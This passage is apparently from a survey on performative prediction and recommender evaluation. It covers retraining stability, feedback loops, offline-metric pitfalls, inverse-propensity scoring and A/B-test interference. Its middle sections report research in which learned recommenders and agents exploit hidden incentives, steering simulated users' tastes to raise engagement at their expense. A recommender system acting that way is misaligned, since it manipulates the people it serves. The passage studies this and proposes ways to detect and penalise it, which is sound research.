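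Retraining can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature. If θ starts slightly above 0, y is positive and retraining moves θ to −1. That makes y negative, so the next retraining moves θ to 1, and the model alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the limit γ/L is also sharp for gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps instead of fully retraining it.

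Retraining can also fail to reach a stable model when the world's response to a forecast jumps suddenly. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is ½ or more, and 1 whenever it is less. With retraining, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that such jumps are common wherever people act on a cutoff. For example, public schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold, and actual graduation rates jump at that threshold. A feed also has a cutoff, because a post ranked just below the last displayed position gets no exposure.

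Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by allowing a mixture of models. Their result covers any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If the developer picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture becomes stable in the long run, however the world responds. In the example with the jump, a developer could retrain on the whole record instead of only the latest round. The forecasts would then run 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and so on, approaching ½. Computer scientists regard finding a single stable model as intractable in general when influence is strong.

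These results help explain why many real systems can retrain for years without their models swinging wildly. They are less useful for predicting whether a particular feed will settle, because its developers rarely know D and a neural network's loss is not convex in its parameters. A stable model may also be a poor one. Theorem 4.3 of Perdomo and colleagues' paper guarantees that stable and optimal models lie close together, but only when ε is small compared with γ. Even an optimal model only minimizes the loss its developer chose, and it may lower that loss by changing people.

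### Lower loss through steering

Ordinary retraining does not optimize for the steering that made the optimal coin forecaster successful, because each round takes the latest data as fixed. A method that compares models by their results after deployment could find such steering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether a method might do so by accident. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if the learning method behaves as though it did not exist, and examines what might reveal it.

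Their first test was a prediction task with two random targets, each with an average of 0, and the intended solution was to predict 0 for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for one target made the other less variable at the next step, so a wrong prediction now would lower the loss later. Learners almost never exploited this under ordinary training. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the surviving learners often gave the wrong prediction that made later targets easier to predict.

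The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more at the current step, but cooperating earns a full point more at the next one. The researchers set the agent to maximize only the current step's reward, so it should have defected. Population-based training again produced many cooperators. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, also produced cooperators in three of five runs, without any outer selection. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly cooperates just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so its estimates wrongly attribute the higher rewards to the current move. Giving a system a short-term objective therefore does not guarantee that it will ignore long-term effects.

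Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing an article increased the user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal to the service depending on how much the top article interested them. Over 20 trials, population-based training sped up both the gains in accuracy and the changes in users' interests and the mix of users. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, those from population-based training caused more change only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that less accurate recommenders could not exploit their influence on users.

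The proposed remedy was to rotate learners through separate copies of the environment, so that no learner benefits from changes it made earlier. This brought undesired behaviour close to the baseline in the two simple tests but did not work well in the news recommender. The researchers wrote the shifts in interest and loyalty into the simulation themselves, so it is not evidence of how easily real readers change. It does show that a change in how engineers select models can increase steering even when the measure of success stays the same. A company that repeatedly keeps whichever ranker had the best results over several weeks is running a broadly similar selection process.

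*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied recommenders that plan ahead. Its simulated users drifted towards tastes they expected the recommender to satisfy. The simulation also made users with certain tastes easier to predict, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users towards those tastes. The study compared a myopic recommender, which maximized immediate engagement, with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the whole sequence of interactions.

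They scored each recommender's choices by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. They then trained a third recommender to maximize all three scores together.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Starting tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
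| Reinforcement learning on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The second recommender is clearly the best by the usual measure, shown in the first column. But its choices would have had slightly negative value to users judging by their original tastes. The myopic recommender also shifted people's tastes, though less, which fits the finding of Jiang and colleagues that a recommender can drive interests to extremes even when it does not plan ahead. The third recommender's high total is unsurprising, since the researchers trained it on that total. The more informative result is that it achieved about 30% less engagement than the second.

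A real platform cannot observe its users' tastes directly. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model of how tastes change, using only records of what earlier recommenders had shown and what users chose. The model correctly gave the third recommender a higher total than the second, the reinforcement learner, but it overestimated the second's score. Judged by users' starting tastes, the reinforcement learner scored −0.08, while the model estimated 1.28. A platform could use this method to flag a suspicious recommender before release, but should not rely on the estimated size of the harm. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded, and that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

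### How far a ranking moves clicks

Whether these theorems apply to a platform depends on how strongly its models influence people. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner define a measure of this influence in *Performative Power*. For a set of changes that a platform could make, its *performative power* is the most that any one of them would alter an outcome, such as a click, on average across users.

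In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much a search engine can influence what people click by changing how it arranges results. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that modified their everyday searches. For each search, the extension randomly chose whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. The change took about 40 milliseconds, too fast for users to notice. Over five months the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all of them on Google.

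The top result normally received 43% of clicks. That fell to 24% when the extension moved the result down one place, and to about 16% when it moved the result down two places. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, moving the top result down while also showing boxes and advertisements cut its clicks by about two thirds.

In every arrangement tested, the result in first place received the most clicks on average, so each ranking was close to performatively stable. An engineer who moved the second result to the top and then sorted the results by the new clicks would find that the clicks supported the new order. Clicks still carried some information about relevance, since Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there. But an engineer could see this only by comparing logs from different arrangements.

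The experiment gives a lower bound on the platform's power, because the researchers tried only mild changes. The estimate also assumes that rearranging one search does not affect the user's behavior in later ones, and the researchers had personally contacted the participants. The experiment measures only the first step of a feedback loop, from ranking to clicks. Google could not retrain on those clicks, and website owners did not have time to respond to losing visitors.

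### A weak signal under strong influence

A shift of 19 percentage points from a single swap is hard to treat as a small disturbance, which is how the convergence theorem treats a model's influence. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, published in July 2026, Hardt starts from the opposite case. The average outcome for an item is

αf* + βf

where f is the deployed model's prediction and f* is a *stable signal*, something that the model does not affect, such as a video's quality. The weights α and β give the strength of the signal and of the model's influence. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video and displays the videos with high predictions more prominently, which lengthens their watch time.

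Retraining with squared loss simply replaces the old prediction with the new average outcome. If β is below 1, the influence of the first model fades. If clicks depend 90% on the model's ranking and 10% on quality, for example, the error shrinks by a tenth per round, and the predictions eventually settle on quality. If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit. Hardt's solution is *regularization*, which here means adding a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. The new prediction becomes

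(αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

and, for positive influence, it converges whenever δ is greater than β − 1.

Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and video B a quality of 2. The signal's weight is only 0.1, the model's influence is 2, and the first model wrongly scores A at 3 and B at 1. Without a penalty, the scores become 6.1 and 2.2, then 12.3 and 4.6, and A's lead keeps growing. With a penalty of δ = 4, they change as follows:

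| Round | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.22 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.076 |
| Limit | 0.033 | 0.067 |

B takes the lead in the fifth round, and the final scores have the right ratio. But they are far too small to be useful as predictions of watch time. This kind of retraining recovers the signal's *direction*, which is enough to rank items but not to estimate how good each one is.

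Hardt's second method rescales all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. This also brings them to the signal's direction for positive influence of any strength, unless they start exactly opposite to it. The error, measured by the tangent of half the angle between the predictions and the signal, is multiplied by at most β/(α + β) each round. A weaker signal therefore takes longer to emerge. Reducing the error tenfold takes about 22 rounds if the signal makes up a tenth of the total weight, and about 229 if it makes up a hundredth.

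The same calculation applies to language models that train on a mixture of human and machine-made text. Suppose each new model trains on 10% fresh human text and 90% text from the previous model. The error in the predicted probability of each next word then shrinks by 10% per round. If people use a certain word 30% of the time in some context and the first model predicts 50%, the second model predicts 48%, and after 22 rounds the prediction is about 32%. This correction is more reassuring when rounds are short. A feed ranker that retrains daily would need about three weeks to complete 22 rounds, but a language model retrained twice a year would need 11 years.

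Convergence is far slower if developers keep all the old machine-made text. With the same 10% share of human text in each addition, the error falls roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so a tenfold reduction would take about ten billion rounds. This matters little if the first model was trained on accurate data, because it then has little error to remove. But if the first model was wrong, a fixed share of fresh human text does not by itself ensure a quick recovery.

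The result also requires the data to keep covering every item or, for text, every context. Regularization does not help with an item that gets no new data, such as video B in the first section if the ranker dropped it, so platforms would still need exploration.

Hardt's convergence results for full retraining assume unlimited data at each round, and even an item that keeps a small share of exposure may have too little. For a video with a true click rate of 10%, reducing the typical error of the estimate to one percentage point takes about 900 showings, or almost two and a half years at one showing a day. Rare phrases in a training corpus present the same problem.

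*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further difficulty with limited data. In the worst case, the people in a sample behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the reverse. A navigation company might test a new model on selected users in San Francisco and find its predictions accurate, but the predictions could then fail when drivers across the Bay Area react. The paper uses German employment records to calculate how far a model's error in the population could exceed its error in the sample when job centres use its predictions to assign training. The upper limit on that gap rises as the centres assign more people to training, so developers can safely conclude less from a sample when their system changes the population more.

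The most doubtful assumption is that a stable signal exists and that the model affects every item similarly. Suppose the influence on A is 3.5, perhaps because A has a striking thumbnail, while the influence on B is 1. With the same penalty of 4, A's score settles at 0.067 and B's at 0.05, so A permanently ranks first even though it is the worse video. Hardt's formulas allow for such differences, and a developer could use them to work out each item's influence from three successive models and correct for it. That calculation fails if the signal or the influence changes over time. If exposure changes what people enjoy, as in the models of the previous section, the signal also depends on the model, and retraining may converge on a taste that earlier models created.

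### A world with memory

The distribution map D(θ) depends only on the current model, not on those deployed before it. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to every model as if it were the first one ever deployed. This is a reasonable approximation for a search page, where a user clicks within seconds, but a poor one for a feed, where users have years of viewing history, accounts they follow and habits formed under earlier rankers. For instance, in a field experiment on the social network X, switching the ranking algorithm off did not simply reverse the effects of switching it on.

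*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) repairs this by making the new data depend on the old data as well as on the model:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁, θₜ)

Here dₜ is the distribution of data at step t, and Tr is a rule for how the world moves from one state to the next. The original theory is the special case in which Tr does not depend on dₜ₋₁. The 2020 paper extends the main results of Perdomo and colleagues to the general case.

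Memory makes a short test misleading, even if the test is run perfectly. Suppose the chance of heads for the coin from earlier moves each week by a tenth of the remaining distance towards the value that the deployed forecast would eventually produce. With θ = 0.2, that chance will rise from 70% to 74%. It reaches 70.4% after one week, 71.4% after four weeks, and 73.6% after 22 weeks. A one-week trial would detect a tenth of the effect, and a developer who retrained every week would always be using data that did not yet reflect the previous model's full effect.

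Earlier convergence proofs for worlds with memory required the data to respond weakly and smoothly to the deployed model. Farina and Perdomo's result about mixtures of models drops that requirement and holds even when the data depend on the entire history of deployed models. But their guarantee compares the models with alternatives only on the data that the actual history produced. If a niche creator quit because an early ranker gave them too little exposure, their videos are missing from all later data. A mixture of rankers could then be stable even though the platform would have served its users better by starting with a different ranker.

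## What evaluation on logged data missed

Developers meet the same limit when they test a new ranker on an old log, which holds only what earlier rankers showed and how people reacted at the time. Researchers still rely on such tests, mostly because few of them have a platform to experiment on. A live test can also take weeks, and it gives some users worse recommendations in the meantime. Some errors in offline tests come from careless design, and researchers can remove them without new data. Others arise because the log lacks information the developer needs.

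### Hiding clicks and guessing them

In the standard test, a developer hides some of each user's past clicks, trains a model on the rest and has it rank items for each user. The model scores well if it puts the hidden items near the top. *Recall@20* is the share of hidden items that the model ranks in its top 20, so a model that places 300 of 1,000 hidden items there scores 0.3. *nDCG* is a related measure that gives more credit for hidden items ranked higher.

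This test counts a recommendation as correct only if the user's hidden clicks include it. Items that the user never saw count as misses, even if the user might have loved them. The score therefore partly measures how closely the new model copies the old one.

A log from a site with no recommender would avoid this problem, but the standard test would still measure the wrong thing. *On the Value of Bandit Feedback for Offline Recommender System Evaluation* (Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile, 2019) points out that the test measures how well a system predicts which item a user will choose next, while a business wants to know whether the user will respond to a recommendation. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) observes that a perfect predictor of behaviour would recommend exactly what people were going to find by themselves. For example, suggesting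 milk to someone who buys it every week would be accurate but useless.

Garcin, Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Offline and online evaluation of news recommender systems at swissinfo.ch*, compared several recommenders on a Swiss news site. Recommending the most popular stories was the best strategy on logged data and the worst with live readers. Recommenders that built a profile of each reader during the visit raised the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that people click on, by up to 35% and made visits 2.5 times as long. To explain this difference, Maksai, Garcin and Faltings (2015) argue in *Predicting Online Performance of News Recommender Systems Through Richer Evaluation Metrics* that popular stories are easy to guess because so many people read them, but that recommending them has little effect on readers who have already seen them elsewhere.

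### Data from the future and weak competition

Developers often choose the clicks they hide for testing at random from the whole log, so the model trains on events that happened after the clicks it has to predict. In *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020) found that models trained this way recommended items that were not yet available at the time of the test click. The more future data a model had, the more its recommendations differed from those of a model without any. This future data also changed which models scored best. They propose following a single timeline for all users, so that a model learns only from what came before each test click.

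A popular design called leave-one-out keeps each user's clicks in order by testing the model on the last one. But users stop at different dates. If Anna's last click was in March and Ben's was in June, the model can learn from Ben's clicks in April and May before it predicts Anna's. Hidasi and Czapp conclude that such overlap makes the test easier than the job of a deployed model, because it hides part of the change in the catalogue and in people's interests.

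Another shortcut, which many researchers use, is to rank each hidden item against 100 random items instead of the whole corpus. An item that the model places 1,490th out of 10,000 then has more than a 90% chance of reaching the top 20, since only about 15 of the 100 random items would typically rank above it. This can change which model appears best. On one large shopping dataset, Hidasi and Czapp found that model A beat model C and that both were far ahead of model B. With 100 random items, B came first, A second and C a distant third. The shortcut saved very little time, because ranking all 172,756 products for 887,369 test cases took about three and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

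The choice of dataset can also make an evaluation misleading. Researchers often use film ratings from MovieLens to test models that learn from the order of a user's actions. In one version of the dataset, about 27% of the ratings have the same timestamp as another rating by the same user, and the file lists each user's ratings by film number. Different users therefore appear to have rated films in the same order. When Hidasi and Czapp removed the part of a model that learns from order, its recall@5 fell by 26% on MovieLens, compared with 14 to 15% on three sets of real shopping sessions. Much of what the model learned from the order of the ratings probably reflected the film numbering.

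Even sensible preparation of the data can favour one kind of model. Recent data may be more relevant, for example, but training only on it can favour models that need fewer examples. In another of their tests, a neural network beat a simple method based on similar sessions by 5.7% when trained on the full history, but did 29.6% worse when both were trained on only the last 14 days.

### Reweighting the log

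A developer can correct for unequal exposure if the old system chose items partly at random and recorded the probabilities. A *policy* here is a rule that gives each item a probability of being the one shown. *Inverse-propensity scoring* estimates how many clicks a new policy would get by giving more weight to records that the new policy would produce more often than the old one, and less weight to the others:

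V(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

In record i of n, xᵢ is the context, the information the system had about the user and the situation, aᵢ is the item it showed, and rᵢ is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The old policy showed that item in that context with probability π₀, and the new one would show it with probability π.

Suppose the old policy showed video A 900 times and video B 100 times in a single context. A got 90 clicks and B got 20, so the old policy's value was 110/1,000, or 0.11 clicks per showing. A new policy would show B 90% of the time.

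| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Showings under the old policy | 900 | 100 |
| Clicks | 90 | 20 |
| Weight (new probability / old probability) | 0.1 / 0.9 = 1/9 | 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 |
| Weighted clicks | 10 | 180 |

The estimate is 190/1,000, or 0.19. This is correct if click rates stay at 10% for A and 20% for B, because 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 20% is 19%. The standard test would have favoured A because A received 90 of the 110 clicks that a developer could hide.

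The correction makes the estimate less precise, because each click on B now counts nine times. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.11 to 0.27. A live trial of the new policy would need about 100 showings to be equally precise, which makes sense because the old policy showed B only 100 times.

Jeunen and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulated shop with 2,000 products and six recommenders. The hidden-click test ranked the recommenders differently from a simulated A/B test. Inverse-propensity scoring, with the largest weights capped, gave wide ranges that almost always contained the true click rate, and sorting the recommenders by the upper ends of those ranges gave the correct order. The exception was a recommender that chose at random, which had too few useful records.

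Now suppose that people tire of B once they see it constantly, and its click rate falls to 8%. The new policy's true value is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 8%, or 0.082. The developer expected 73% more clicks and gets 25% fewer. A bigger log would have made the developer more confident in the wrong estimate without correcting it. With a million records in the same proportions, the margin of error around 0.19 would shrink to about a quarter of a percentage point.

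The error comes from assuming that a new policy changes only which items are shown. *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (Aouali, Benhalloum et al., 2021) describes a log as the product of the contexts that arise, the items the policy shows in each one, and users' reactions to those items. Inverse-propensity scoring replaces the old policy's choices with the new policy's and leaves the contexts and reactions as they were. In the terms of performative prediction, it accounts for how a model changes its data by selecting different items, but not for changes in how people react to an item or in who still uses the service.

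### Items that the old system rarely or never showed

The formula also fails if the old policy had no chance of showing an item. Suppose a new policy would split its showings equally between A and a third video, C, that the old policy never showed. A's weight is 0.5/0.9 and B's is 0, so the estimate is 0.05. If C's real click rate is 30%, the true value is 0.20. The calculation effectively gives C a click rate of zero. It produces no error message because C isn't in the log, so the developer never has to divide by C's zero probability.

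Averaging the weights over the whole log can reveal the gap. The average should be about 1, but here it is 0.5 because half of the new policy's showings have no counterpart in the data. Dividing the estimate by 0.5 gives 0.10, but this assumes that C is exactly as good as A. The log contains no showings of C, so any estimate of C's performance from it is a guess.

Giving every item a tiny chance of exposure satisfies the formula's conditions but may not make its estimates useful. Aouali and colleagues imagine a system with just over a million items and a million records for one context. The system shows its top-ranked item 99% of the time and divides the other 1% evenly among the rest, so each of those has a one in 100 million chance per showing. If one of them appears once and gets a click, that click has a weight of 100 million when the formula is used to evaluate a policy that would always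 show that item. Dividing by the million records gives an estimated click rate of 10,000%.

Completely random recommendations give every item an equal chance of being shown, but they still leave few useful records. Maksai and colleagues used a log from swissinfo in which a program had picked stories at random from a pool of 200. They kept only the records in which the random pick matched what another recommender would have chosen, which left 266 of 55,587. The resulting click rates followed the real ones fairly well over time. But swissinfo displays three recommendations at once, and there are almost eight million ways to choose and order three stories from 200. When the researchers tested only the third position, their predictions had little relation to the real results, because whether someone clicks on the third story depends on the first two.

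Developers therefore often cap the weights, for example by treating any weight above 100 as 100. In *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018) examined how well this works at Criteo, an online advertising company. In their example A/B test, estimates were stable enough only with a cap below about 100, but guaranteeing a small bias would have required a cap above 10²³. Capping also puts new ideas at a disadvantage, because the largest weights belong to recommendations that the new system would make much more often than the old one.

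One correction is to divide the result by the average of the capped weights, which assumes that the new system's showings that capping leaves out would do as well as the rest. Gilotte and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails. Registered customers are a tenth of the users, and each is worth 10 under the old system and 12 under the new one. Everyone else is worth 1 under both, so the average value rises from 1.9 to 2.1. If capping removes 30% of the weight for registered customers and none for the others, the corrected estimate for the new system is only 1.8, which makes it look worse than the old one. Applying the correction separately to each group gives the right answer, 2.1.

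### Offline scores compared with live results

Gilotte and colleagues then compared four versions of the method with the results of 39 A/B tests at Criteo, covering a few hundred billion recommendations. They measured success by clicks.

| Estimate | Correlation with the live change | Predicted improvements that were real | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped weights | −0.15 | 28% | 64% |
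| Capped, one overall correction | 0.24 | 47% | 33% |
| Capped, correction by group | 0.36 | 53% | 28% |
| Capped, correction for each context | 0.49 | 56% | 16% |

The last version would have stopped relatively few good systems from reaching a live test, which is what Criteo cared about most. It would be a poor replacement for live tests, because almost half of the improvements it predicted weren't real. These estimates are quite uncertain because there were only 39 tests. The ranges for neighbouring rows overlap, except for the share of real improvements missed, which the overall correction clearly reduced. Part of the mismatch must also come from noise in the live results.

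The comparison favoured the offline method in one respect. The logs came from the control groups of the same A/B tests, so the offline and live results covered the same period, and the weights did not have to correct for a change of season or a new catalogue. Each new system also ran on only part of Criteo's traffic, so the comparison provides little evidence about what happens once everyone has it.

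Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020) reached a more encouraging conclusion in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* after testing eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. In the larger environments, about 1,000 users could rate about 1,700 items. The researchers collected 100,000 ratings, scored each recommender on them offline, and then let it make recommendations and retrain on the responses until there were 200,000 ratings. In all six environments, recommenders with better offline scores tended to recommend items that users rated more highly. Beyond a certain point, however, a better nDCG, which measures ranking quality, brought very little improvement in ratings.

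This result is limited evidence about ordinary logs, because Krauth and colleagues drew the initial ratings uniformly from all pairs of users and items. They did this to remove exposure bias so they could study the effects of retraining and changing tastes. They found that offline scores can be useful when the data are unusually good.

Even with such data, the loop changed some results in ways that offline scores did not predict. In one environment, recommending a topic increased the user's liking for it, although too much repetition caused boredom. A recommender that gave everyone the items with the highest average rating scored about the same offline as one that predicted ratings at random. After deployment it did much better, because it had changed its users' tastes. Average liking for each topic started near 3 on a five-point scale, and by the end it was above 4.5 for two of them. With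 fixed tastes, the same recommender did no better than the random one. Another recommender, AutoRec, started barely better than random but soon matched the best systems once it had trained on reactions to its own recommendations.

Offline scores have also predicted live results well on a real platform. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, describe an experiment at OTTO, a German online retailer. They trained one model with an adjustable setting for how much it favours items people will click on over items they will buy. In a two-week test in 2024, they randomly divided users into five groups, each with a different setting and about 5.3 million impressions. A 1% higher recall@20 went with a click-through rate about 0.9% higher and a rate of purchases per click 0.2% lower. The extra clicks more than made up for the lower purchase rate, and OTTO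 sold more units.

The five versions shared the same architecture and training data, so any bias in the log probably affected them all similarly. That makes it easier for an offline score to rank them correctly. The margin of error for the click result is narrow, 0.87 to 0.93, because there were 26.5 million impressions, but there were only five offline scores to compare. OTTO has good evidence for using recall to adjust this model, but much weaker evidence for using it to choose between this model and a completely different one.

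*Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint* (Hauck, Huber and colleagues, 2025) compares different kinds of model on the video service of ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster. The data was split by date to keep future data out of training. A neural network had the best offline score, with an nDCG of 0.099, against 0.094 for ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to those a user has watched. In a two-week live test with 109,318 users, people watched on average 49.7% of a video that ItemKNN recommended and 44.7% of one from the neural network. ItemKNN also had a slightly higher click-through rate, though that could have been chance. ItemKNN took 14 minutes to train, while the neural network took almost four hours.

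The offline test at ARD may still have been right about what it measured. Predicting which videos people will start is a different task from finding videos they will keep watching, and an offline lead of about 5% is small. At swissinfo, by contrast, the offline test ranked first the strategy that performed worst live.

Developers can narrow the gap by measuring more than accuracy. Maksai and colleagues used offline scores to predict how the click-through rate would change over time on three news sites. On two, accuracy alone gave worse predictions than assuming a constant rate. On swissinfo, the typical error was about 0.05 percentage points with accuracy alone and 0.02 when they added measures of how varied, unexpected and wide-ranging the recommendations were. But the best formula differed between sites and between algorithms, so a developer would need some live data from their own site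 to fit it.

### Which error each remedy corrects

The remedies are not substitutes for one another, and each has its own price.

| Remedy | Error it corrects | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting all data at one date | Learning from the future | Reliable timestamps |
| Ranking against the whole corpus | False rankings from weak competition | More computing time |
| Inverse-propensity weights | Unequal exposure among items the old system showed | Recorded probabilities and many records |
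| Capping with local corrections | Wild estimates from rarely shown items | An assumption that similar cases perform alike |
| Exploration before the test | Missing reactions to unshown items | Users who put up with some poor recommendations |
| Simulation | Ignoring how users respond to deployment | A believable model of people |

Aouali and colleagues, most of whom worked at Criteo, favour simulation. They argue that the standard scores correlate too poorly with live results and that inverse-propensity scoring is not viable in production. Three of them, Jeunen, Rohde and Vasile, had found that the method worked well in their own experiment two years earlier. The two positions are compatible, since that experiment had only 2,000 products and recorded probabilities for every recommendation. But a simulator can include a fall in B's click rate only if its designer has thought of it, and the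 designer would still have to guess its size.

Developers can measure the fall in B's click rate by changing its exposure in steps. Suppose the rate drops linearly from 20% when B gets 10% of showings to 8% when it gets 90%. If the developer first raises B's share to 30%, the estimate from the old log is 0.13 clicks per showing, but the actual figure would be 0.121 because B's rate has fallen to 17%. That gap gives the developer reason to distrust the estimate of 0.19 for a 90% share. In this example, the best share for B is about 38%, which yields 0.122 clicks per showing, and no amount of data from the old policy could have identified it.

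## What live A/B tests missed

A live A/B test avoids the guesswork of offline evaluation because real users react to what each recommender shows them. The test assigns users at random, so the two groups, or *arms*, should differ only in the recommendations they get. But random assignment separates only the users, while both recommenders usually keep training on the same log and choosing from the same corpus. The results in one arm therefore partly depend on the recommender in the other.

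Suppose the new recommender suggests several unknown singers, and its users like one of them. Their clicks go into the shared log, the old recommender trains on that log overnight, and the next day it recommends the same singer to its own users. Both groups benefit from the discovery, but only the new recommender's users had to listen to the singers they didn't like.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. It can occur even without retraining, because two recommenders may share the features they use to make decisions, as *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) points out. For example, LinkedIn's popularity counts would include clicks from both arms.

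### The effect of a full launch

A platform runs a test to find out what would change if everyone got the new recommender. Brennan and colleagues write Yᵢ(z, d) for the outcome of user i, such as viewing time, under recommender z trained on data d, where z is 1 for the new recommender and 0 for the old one. The *total treatment effect* is the average over all users of

Yᵢ(1, d₁) − Yᵢ(0, d₀)

where d₁ is the data that would exist if everyone had the new recommender, and d₀ is the data that would exist if everyone had the old one.

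An ordinary A/B test doesn't measure what would happen if every user had the new recommender, or if every user had the old one. In a drug trial, the patients who take the drug show roughly what would happen if everyone took it. In a recommender test, however, both groups get recommendations based on data from both groups. Adding more users makes each group's average more precise but doesn't correct for this mixing.

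A good test should not remove every feedback loop. A recommender will learn from its own data after launch, so Brennan and colleagues want the test to include that loop and cut only the one between the two recommenders. Their simplified model is

Yᵢ = β(z) + δ(z)M + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ γ(z, zⱼ)

Here β is the recommender's direct effect, M is the size of the corpus and δ is the gain from each extra item. The last term is what the recommender learns from other users. The weight wᵢⱼ measures how much user j's data inform user i's recommendations, and γ is the value of those data, which can depend on both the recommender that uses them and the one that collected them.

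For example, suppose we ignore corpus size and measure the outcome in minutes of viewing per day. The new recommender explores more, so its direct effect is 9 minutes, against 10 for the old one. But its data are more informative. Training only on the new recommender's data adds 4 minutes for any recommender, while training only on the old one's data adds 2.

| | New recommender | Old recommender | Difference |
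|---|---|---|---|
| Full launch of each | 13 | 12 | +1 |
| Ordinary test, half the users each | 12 | 13 | −1 |
| Same test with separate logs | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Test that assigns clusters of similar users | 12.8 | 12.2 | +0.6 |

The ordinary test would lead the platform to reject the better recommender. Separate logs stop the old recommender from benefiting from the new one's discoveries, but they also halve the data each one has, which hurts the new one more. The last row applies if four fifths of the data relevant to each user come from the user's own cluster.

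### Three ways to separate the arms

In a *data-diverted* test (third row of the table), each recommender trains only on its own users' data. A new recommender with a small share of users loses the most data. The platform can make the comparison fairer by creating two equal arms and leaving everyone else out of the analysis, though both recommenders will still have less data than after a full launch. *BAFF* (2026), a paper on advertising auctions, proposes a range of filters that share only part of the log, to provide more data than a data-diverted test with less bias than sharing the whole log. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping one log and weighting each record by how likely it is to have come from each arm. Brennan and colleagues object that these probabilities may be hard to estimate in practice.

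A *cluster-randomized* test puts similar users in the same arm, so that most of the data relevant to them come from the recommender that serves them. But its results are less precise than those of a test that assigns users one by one. Brennan and colleagues roughly estimate that assigning a million users in 10,000 equal clusters would make the margin of error about ten times as wide.

A *user-corpus co-diverted* test divides both users and items between the arms, and each user can see only items from their own arm. This also prevents a video that one recommender discovers from becoming popular in the other arm. But each recommender has a smaller corpus as well as less data, which may reduce one recommender's performance more than the other's.

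Brennan and colleagues compared the designs in a simulation with 100 users and 1,000 items, which arrived ten at a time over 100 rounds. They tested four recommenders in pairs: one with perfect knowledge of users' tastes, one that chose at random, and two that learned from past choices. To find the true result for each recommender, they ran it in both arms at once. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overstated how often users accepted a recommender's items by a factor of nearly ten. The error usually shrank as that recommender's share of users grew, which suggests that it had benefited from the other's exploration.

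All three designs reduced the error. In the main comparison, co-diversion reduced it most and clustering least. Co-diversion may have done well because halving both users and items keeps the number of users per item the same. Clustering's advantage was that it didn't introduce a new error in the opposite direction.

Brennan and colleagues also looked for leakage in a live test on a large recommender system. The test assigned whole countries to treatment or control, and the recommender boosted recently published content only in the treated ones. Among the control countries, engagement with recent content rose more in those whose users tended to watch the same things as users in treated countries. Among the treated countries, this kind of overlap made almost no difference.

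The likely explanation is that the shared system learned which new items were good from the treated countries' data. But this part of the study compares countries before and during the test, and countries that watch the same content may also follow the same trends for other reasons. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is not fully rigorous evidence of how much clustering helps.

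### What exploration was worth

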